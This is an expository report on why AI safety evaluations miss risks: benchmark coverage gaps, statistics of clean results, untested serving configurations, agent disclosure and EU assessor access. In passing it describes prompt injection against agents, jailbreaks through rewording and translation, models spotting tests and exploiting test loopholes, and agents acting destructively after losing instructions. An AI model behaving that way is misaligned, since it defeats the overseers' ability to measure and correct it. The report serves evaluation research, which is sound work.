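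Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used this method on 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They chose five from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google cite in public documents, leaving out pure tests of coding and mathematics. The sixth was a newer exam written by experts. They took their list of harms from the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The list's 22 entries are 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do).

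Sorting so many questions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the job to an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first compared its choices with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A question could count under several entries. The table shows the three largest entries and some of the smallest:

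| Entry in the EU list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
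| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Seventeen of the 22 entries have at least one question, so coverage is 77 percent. Coverage falls to 55 percent if an entry needs at least 100 questions to count, and to 27 percent if it needs at least 1,000. The five questions under autonomy may have been put there by mistake, since the AI model that sorted them did not always agree with the experts.

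Some entries with many questions are also weaker than they look. Prandi and colleagues found 9,502 questions about handling several kinds of input, such as text and images, but most were text-only and described a picture or diagram in words. The 813 questions under "misalignment with human intent" mostly came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer all of these correctly and still act against its user's wishes. A high question count is therefore poor evidence that the suite tests a harm, although an empty entry is good evidence of a gap.

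### Agents and their working conditions

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. To see how well researchers had tested agents for safety, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. They compared each one with ten categories of risk and recorded which risks it was mainly designed to test:

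| Risk | Benchmarks designed to test it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Escape from human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in ways the user did not intend | 4 |
| Damage to the surroundings, including physical harm | 3 |
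| Lack of robustness | 0 |

An agent lacks robustness if, for example, it refuses a dangerous request but carries it out when the request is reworded, or if one early mistake leads to a series of others. Seven benchmarks touched on robustness but were not designed to test it.

The paper's first author assigned the categories. Three AI models then reviewed the assignments and suggested no change to 99.1 percent of them. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates their reliability, because the models saw the existing answers and may have been biased toward accepting them. The railway's wire counts have to be independent for a similar reason.

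The researchers also recorded the conditions of each test. In 34 of the 40 benchmarks, the agent worked in an isolated, artificial setting, and only one benchmark used live systems. In 26, the agent had a small, fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measured safety but not useful work, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score.

None of the benchmarks tested what happens when an agent runs out of room for its instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may act without asking. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions in this way. Any agent that works for long enough will have its earlier text summarized, but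 a short test may end before that happens.

Li and colleagues argue that artificial settings make agents look safer than they are. In one benchmark with real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks that gave them an opportunity. In another with simulated tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time. This comparison is weak evidence for their claim because the benchmarks also used different tasks and counted failures differently.

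Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 tested only risks that researchers already understood, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of harmful requests. Another 33 looked for new forms of an expected risk, and five tested problems well known in machine learning but largely ignored by safety researchers. Only two looked for harms that nobody had anticipated. The reviewers regard these counts as indications of a trend.

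According to the same review, 143 of the benchmarks tested a single exchange, in which the model receives one message and gives one answer. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. Anyone using one of the other 138 has to read the test items to find its gaps.

### The same requests in other languages

Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically compared an agent's safety across languages or cultures. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small experiment to see whether such an omission matters for a chatbot. Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and machine-translated each into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The originals and translations were given to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

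None of the 75 answers in English was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3 percent) in the other five languages. The count ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Gaikwad calculates that if the real rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 770 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent trials, although they came from the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing Tagalog alone with English avoids this problem and gives a probability of about 3 percent.

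The experiment does not show why the answers differed. The translations may have changed the requests, or the judging model may have made more mistakes in languages it knew less well. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, for instance. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which is fair for a test of one small model. It gives developers a reason to test other languages, but the 9.3 percent figure may not apply to larger models.

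### Does the list decide the answer?

A critic could object that these audits mostly reflect the auditor's choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about self-replication or evading human oversight, but Li and colleagues counted six benchmarks on escape from human control, including RepliBench, which has 86 tasks related to self-replication. Both counts can be correct because the researchers looked at different benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose general question-and-answer tests that developers often cite in public, while Li and colleagues included only tests in which the model takes actions.

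Prandi and colleagues say they wanted to compare what the EU requires with the evidence companies offer publicly, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests. Their results support that comparison but not the paper's broader claim that there is no standardised way to detect these capabilities, because a study of six benchmarks cannot establish what the others contain.

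The list of harms matters as much as the choice of benchmarks. The EU list has no separate entry for sycophancy, so an audit based on it could have missed the gap in OpenAI's tests. Li and colleagues include sycophancy in their category for pursuing a goal in unintended ways. That category has four benchmarks, so a missing test for sycophancy would not leave it empty. An auditor can also create as many empty categories as they like by dividing the list more finely.

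A specific finding, such as "no release test measures sycophancy", is much harder to dismiss than a count of empty entries, because anyone with access to the tests can check it. Findings are also harder to dismiss if the auditor takes the list of what to test from a document the developer has already accepted. For example, OpenAI could hardly have objected to an audit based on its own Model Spec.

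Even a list of harms that everyone accepts can be incomplete. Gaikwad argues that people who write such lists tend to leave out harms they have never encountered, and that automated attacks on a model cannot correct this, because a program that searches a fixed list cannot detect what is missing from it. He compares this with a 1993 study of cash machine fraud. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of the banks' codes, but almost all the fraud came from faulty equipment, careless installation and the way people used the system.

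This argument applies to programs that search a fixed list, but researchers can also use AI in a more open-ended way. Yu and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote test questions that revealed kinds of failure nobody had predicted. People without a checklist can notice new problems too. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off had found a sign of a harm the release tests did not cover.

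### What a clean result proves

Suppose a suite does include a harm, and the model passes every test for it. If the model fails a proportion p of the time, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 percent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
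- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the real rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI benchmarks. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour on purpose. The table gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate will pass every test. The first column is for a suite the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is for one the size of the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined.

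| Real failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that critics who call benchmarks nearly worthless are wrong about common failures but right to worry about rare ones. A suite of 520 tests will almost certainly catch a model that fails once in a hundred requests, but will probably miss one that fails once in ten thousand. With millions of users, even that lower rate could cause many failures.

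These figures depend on the tests being independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of one request. Suppose 3,000 requests come in families of ten, and the results within each family have a correlation of 0.1. By Kaur's formula, they provide about as much information as 3,000 ÷ 1.9, or 1,579, independent requests. This raises the upper bound from 0.1 to roughly 0.19 percent.

The tests must also represent real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is unsurprising, since most users are not trying to cause harm. A better comparison would use messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

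Two benchmarks for the same risk can give opposite results. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two benchmarks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. On InjecAgent, all three models resisted all 50 attacks, which puts an upper bound of about 6 percent on the attack success rate. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded every time. The researchers think the AgentDojo result is real because the models ranked similarly across its simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace could produce the same pattern. If the result is real, the 6 percent bound applies to little beyond attacks like those in InjecAgent.

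A test can also be unrepresentative because the model detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Kaur recommends running the same tests on a model known to have the dangerous capability, much as programmers plant a fault in a program to see whether their tests catch it. If the tests rarely expose the capability in that model, a clean result on another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models for comparison but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

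### Adding the untested share

Now suppose that developers never tested a share u of the system's use. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in the tested and untested parts, weighted by their shares of use. The clean result limits the first rate to about 3/n. Nothing limits the second, which could be as high as 100 percent, so the upper bound on the whole is:

(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If n is 3,000 and u is 10 percent, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 percent + 10 percent, or about 10.1 percent. The tested part contributes only 0.09 percentage points. The table shows how little more testing helps:

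| Tests without a failure | Nothing untested | 1% of use untested | 10% of use untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

With 10 percent of use untested, running a hundred times as many tests lowers the bound by less than one percentage point. Similarly, testing the shutdown valve more often could not reveal the failures that the test missed.

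Kaur makes a more extreme version of the same point. If the tests cover only a tiny part of real use, u is close to 100 percent and so is the bound. A clean result then gives no useful upper limit on failures in real use unless someone can justify an assumption about how tested and untested use are related.

A developer might reasonably reply that a model is very unlikely to fail every time in the untested part. To allow for this, the developer can replace the final u in the formula with u × c, where c is the highest failure rate they consider plausible there. Suppose a model has refused 3,000 harmful requests in English, and a tenth of the harmful requests it receives are in other languages. If c is the 9.3 percent that Gaikwad measured, the bound falls from 10.1 to about 1.0 percent. That is still ten times the bound for English alone, and it assumes that a result from one small model applies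 to a different one.

The developer also has to estimate u, which requires data on how people use the system. Yu and colleagues cite estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which about 5.9 percent of requests involved sexual content and 0.05 percent involved self-harm. Leaving out sexual content would add over a hundred times as much to the bound as leaving out self-harm. But the formula weights every failure equally, and one bad answer to a suicidal person could matter more than many other failures.

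The easiest improvement is usually to spread the same number of tests more widely. If the 3,000 tests were a random sample of all use, about 300 of them would fall in the previously untested tenth. If none of the tests failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1 percent instead of 10.1 percent. The developer needs a record of real use to draw such a sample, and a new product has no such record before its release.

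## One AI model served in several configurations

An evaluation suite that covers every harm still tests only the configuration it runs on. A configuration is one combination of model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting. Developers often test the bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer, but customers use the model with other software around it.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant to cancel an order. The table follows the request through the system:

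| What happens | Part involved | How it might differ from the test |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's software adds standing orders, such as when to allow a cancellation | system instructions | the shop rewrote them after the tests |
| A filter checks the customer's message | safeguard | the tests ran without it |
| A router sends the message to a server | hosting company and hardware | the developer tested on its own service, but the shop uses a cloud company with different chips |
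| The model requests the order's details | model version | the developer has since updated the model |
| Other software looks up the order and returns the details to the model | scaffold and tools | the tests used an imitation database, or no tools |
| The model writes an answer, and a second filter checks it | safeguard | the shop chose a looser setting |
| If a filter objects or the model is unavailable, another model answers | fallback model | nobody ran the tests on it |

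The scaffold is the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools and feeds the results back. If each of these eight parts had only two variants, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible configurations. A test of the bare model covers one version on one set of servers and skips most of the other parts.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, a connection for other companies' software, and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving equipment and software:

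| Fault | Models | Routes and share of requests | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI | 5 August to 18 September |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API only; share not published | 25 August to 2 September |
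| Likely words dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own API only; share not published | late August to 12 September |

The first fault was in the router. Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one). The router sent some short, ordinary requests to these servers, which gave worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company divided work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

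A benchmark average can hide a fault like this. Suppose the right servers answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and the wrong ones 70 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests misdirected, the score would fall by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one point. If the testers had sent their questions directly to the right servers, the score would not have fallen at all. Anthropic corrected the router and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

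The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been unlikely, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting. Anthropic restored the old setting and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which suggests it had no such test before.

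In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision. Removing it exposed the third fault, which was in the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chips. This fault caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens to sometimes give completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of requests processed together.

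The compiler fault could spare a question once and affect it the next time, so a single test could easily miss it. The fault's behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Developers of aircraft software run their tests with and without coverage probes to guard against a similar effect. Anthropic withdrew the change and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

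Anthropic had checked its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these checks missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which is another form of masking. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one.

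All three faults affected the quality of the model's answers. They show that a model can behave differently on one route for weeks before its developer finds out why. Anthropic's account is not evidence of a safety failure, because it does not report any harmful answers or failed safeguards resulting from them.

### A fault in the tool instead of the model

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time in the software and settings of Claude Code. The software developer Willison (2026) stressed that the models themselves were not to blame. The company had made three changes:

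- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, to save time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks.
- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
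- On 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic found that this reduced the quality of the code in combination with other changes to the instructions.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's staff and customers had been using different versions of the tool, that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and that the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality. A tester needs a separate set of about 2,900 questions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent correct at the usual 5 percent significance level. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

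Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code, doing less research first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, although the symptoms she reported closely match those Anthropic described.

According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected. Anyone who tested the models through it in those weeks could have correctly concluded that they were working normally, while Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same models.

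### Measuring safety with different scaffolds

An experiment published in March 2026 examined whether a scaffold also changes how safely a model behaves. The researchers tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) in four configurations:

- direct: the model receives the question and answers it
- ReAct: the model can take up to five rounds and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad
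- multi-agent: the same model, with different instructions, criticises the answer, which the first agent may then revise once
- map-reduce: the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers them separately and combines the results

The 2,617 test items came from four sets of benchmarks: 800 on social bias (BBQ), 817 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 on sycophancy, and 500 on whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The tests produced 62,808 answers, of which the researchers analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were the 2,000 on sycophancy that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

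| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The researchers decided in advance to treat an average change of less than two points as negligible, and two of the three scaffolds met that standard. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. These results are good evidence that not every scaffold makes a model less safe.

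However, some models changed much more than the averages. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 32.2 percent of its answers, down from 49.0 percent, while Llama 4 improved from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. The average change across the five models tested for sycophancy was 0.4 points. A company that uses one of these models needs the result for that model with the company's own scaffold.

### Separating the scaffold from the answer format

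Part of the map-reduce loss came from the test format. Three of the four sets used multiple-choice questions, and when map-reduce split a question, the smaller questions rarely included the answer options. The researchers therefore reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions on five models with the options attached to each smaller question.

Of the 1,000 answers in each configuration, 854 were safe when the models answered directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60 percent of the loss overall, from 91 percent for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The rest of the loss may be a real effect of splitting the task, but the experiment can't prove it, because restoring the options also changed the instructions.

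In a separate comparison, five models answered matched questions both as multiple choice and in their own words:

| Benchmark | Safe answers, multiple choice | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |

Switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers changed the sycophancy score by almost 20 points, far more than any scaffold changed the overall average. The difference may come partly from the marking, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another AI model judged the free-form ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models are safer when they answer in their own words. A developer that compares a multiple-choice test of the bare model with a free-form test of the finished product may mistake the effect of the format change for an effect of the scaffold.

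The instructions inside a scaffold can affect accuracy more than the number of steps. In one test, six models answered 300 of the bias questions and reviewed their answers in several steps. Accuracy changed by less than four points with mild instructions, but forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral) with the same number of steps. The models more often answered that it was impossible to tell, even when the text contained the answer.

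These results apply to fairly simple scaffolds and to bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. The experiment did not test dangerous capabilities such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Its ReAct agent could not browse the web or send email, so the small change in its score is weak evidence about agents that can.

### How many agents have published tests of their own

Few developers publish safety tests of the agents they sell. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

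| What the developer has published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks and how it tested for them. The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents had very high levels of autonomy, and that developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those 13.

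The index counts publications, and some developers may have run tests they kept private. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and letters to the developers, and did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The figures therefore show how little an outsider can check, but not how many agents went untested.

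For some agents, no single company controls the whole configuration. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers have no way to inspect the model. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose among models from different providers, which adds more configurations.

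### When a test of the bare model is enough

Developers have a reasonable case for testing the bare model, because the result can be reused. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, as Staufer and colleagues point out. If a test shows that one of these models readily gives dangerous instructions, every company that builds on it can learn of the risk from that test.

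A passing test result is harder to apply to another configuration than a failing one. A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack by answering questions might succeed with a web browser, a place to run programs and many attempts. Security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carry out commands. A question-and-answer test can show how a model responds to such text, but not what the browser will then do.

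The other argument for bare-model testing is that testing without safeguards gives a more cautious estimate of risk. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 90 percent of those answers. The rate for the whole system is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. If the filter blocked nothing, the rate would be 2 percent, so the bare-model result is an upper limit. This holds as long as requests in deployment are similar to those in the test, the deployed model behaves like the tested one, and the other parts of the system can only block answers.

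According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This can be a sensible decision, but a company that claims a system is safe because of its safeguards has to test the safeguards too.

The upper limit no longer holds if a safeguard sends requests to a fallback model instead of blocking them. Suppose the main model fails on 1 percent of dangerous requests, the fallback fails on 5 percent, and a filter diverts 90 percent of these requests to the fallback. If the diverted requests are typical, the system's failure rate is 0.1 × 1 percent + 0.9 × 5 percent, or 4.6 percent. The safeguard would make the system more than four times as likely to fail as the main model, which is the one the developer tested.

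The bare-model result can also be too favourable when a scaffold splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts, or when new instructions override the behaviour seen in the test. Even a filter that only blocks can make some test claims too favourable, for instance by stopping harmless medical questions and so increasing the number of wrongful refusals.

Testing the model and the safeguards separately can leave the connection between them untested, as with the conductors at Fermi 2. The model and the filter may each pass their tests even though nobody has connected the filter on one of the cloud platforms. To detect this, a tester has to send requests through the complete system on each platform.

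Eight parts with two variants each can be combined in 256 ways, too many for a developer to run its full evaluation suite on each. Six well-chosen configurations include every pair of variants from different parts. Testing those six could reveal an instruction that causes trouble only with a particular scaffold, but could still miss a fault that needs three particular variants at once.

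## What outside assessors of AI can inspect

An outside assessor can usually send questions to an AI system and read its answers, but cannot see which model version, filters or instructions produced them. That makes it hard to establish what an inspector of a reactor or a railway would ask for first: what is in the system, what the operator claims on the basis of its tests, and which parts the records show the tests exercised. For an AI system, the assessor needs:

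- an inventory of the deployed system, including the model versions, instructions, safeguards, tools and scaffolds in use
- the exact configuration in which each test ran
- the raw results, meaning the model's full answers and actions as well as its scores
- the ability to run further tests

Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more commonly exploit loopholes in their tests. A model that does this can get the same score as one that did the task properly, so assessors need the full record of its actions to tell the difference.

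Some assessors can get more access than others. The table covers a developer that follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose AI models.

| What the assessor needs | The public | An outside evaluator before release | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | at most a summary | the model's specification and standing instructions, as appropriate | list of model versions; description of the surrounding software on request |
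| Configuration tested | no detail required | known for the evaluator's own tests | description of how each relevant test ran |
| Raw results | at most a summary | the evaluator's own; the developer's past results, as appropriate | all relevant results, with a sample of the model's answers |
| Further tests | on the public product | yes, for a limited time | yes, using its legal powers |

### What companies publish

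Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI depend on public information and products. They point out that this information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. System cards are the obvious place for such details, but few agents have their own. If a card gives a score for "the model" without naming the instructions, filters and tools used, an assessor cannot match the score to an entry in the inventory.

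Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

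These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more than it promises. Scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Vague commitments still hinder assessors, because if a company's framework calls for tests "as appropriate", nobody outside the company can establish that it skipped one.

A law that relies on these frameworks has the same weakness. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If the framework never promised to test each configuration, a regulator would struggle to punish a developer for leaving one out.

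### What the EU code requires

The EU code covers testing in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow the chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report on it. The contents most useful for checking coverage are:

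- the model versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ
- the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring method and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out

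The last item helps an assessor separate results from different configurations, because evaluators often test a version with few safeguards that ordinary users may never have access to. The code also requires companies to test how well their safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them.

A sample of five records will usually miss a rare fault, as will an aircraft certifier's sample of requirements. If 1 percent of the records show that a tool was disconnected, a sample of five has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of them. An assessor would need 299 records to raise that chance to 95 percent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it may have no reason to if the first five records look normal.

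The code comes close to requiring tests of the deployed configuration. Companies must test under conditions that match expected use, for instance with equivalent scaffolds and tools. They must also keep a detailed description of how the model fits into larger systems and how the software components feed into one another, and give it to the AI Office on request. But this covers only what the company knows, and it may know little about an agent that a customer's customer has built on its model.

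The code's definition of a model generally includes all the versions that together create the risk, such as the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. An assessor could therefore list these versions and look for a test result for each, much as the NRC asked reactor operators to compare their drawings with their test procedures. The code requires companies to run tests and keep most of the records needed for this comparison, but it does not require anyone to check each version and report those without results.

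### Outside evaluators under the code

The code normally requires companies to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own. It defines evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and if the company doesn't control their conclusions. Evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and some of its internal calculations. Under the code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most risks and test methods.

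This access would let evaluators discover much more than the public can, but their task is to evaluate a risk, and they may see only the version the company gives them. An evaluator could test that version well and report on it accurately without learning that customers can also buy a version with a looser filter, which would remain untested.

The requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. The first applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight tests of ability, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk.

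The second exception saves companies from repeating work on near-identical models, but it may also let gaps in earlier testing persist. A model released before the code was published can serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If nobody ever tested the reference model with a web browser, comparing the two models on question-and-answer benchmarks would not show how the new one behaves with a browser.

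After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can choose to investigate a neglected configuration, and the public would eventually learn what they found. But nobody has to assign an evaluator to each configuration, so several might examine the same popular product while another goes untested.

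The company must update its report if the model's abilities, tools or integration into other systems change materially. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the update before releasing it. Its most capable models generally need a new report at least every six months, even if nothing material has changed. These rules are sensible, but the company decides first what is material. Anthropic made its three damaging changes to Claude Code within about six weeks in spring 2026, and each may have looked minor at the time. An assessor who relied on a six-monthly report could have missed all of them.

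### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to run evaluations to check whether a company complies with the law or to investigate a risk to society at large.

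The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request access to a model through an API, and to its source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the equipment that hosts it. It can also ask for the same access as the company's own employees, and to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running.

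Access to the servers that host a model is especially useful for checking configurations. When Anthropic's router sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, a tester with only an API connection could not have seen where each request went. An assessor with server access could confirm which version of the model gave each answer and whether a filter was connected.

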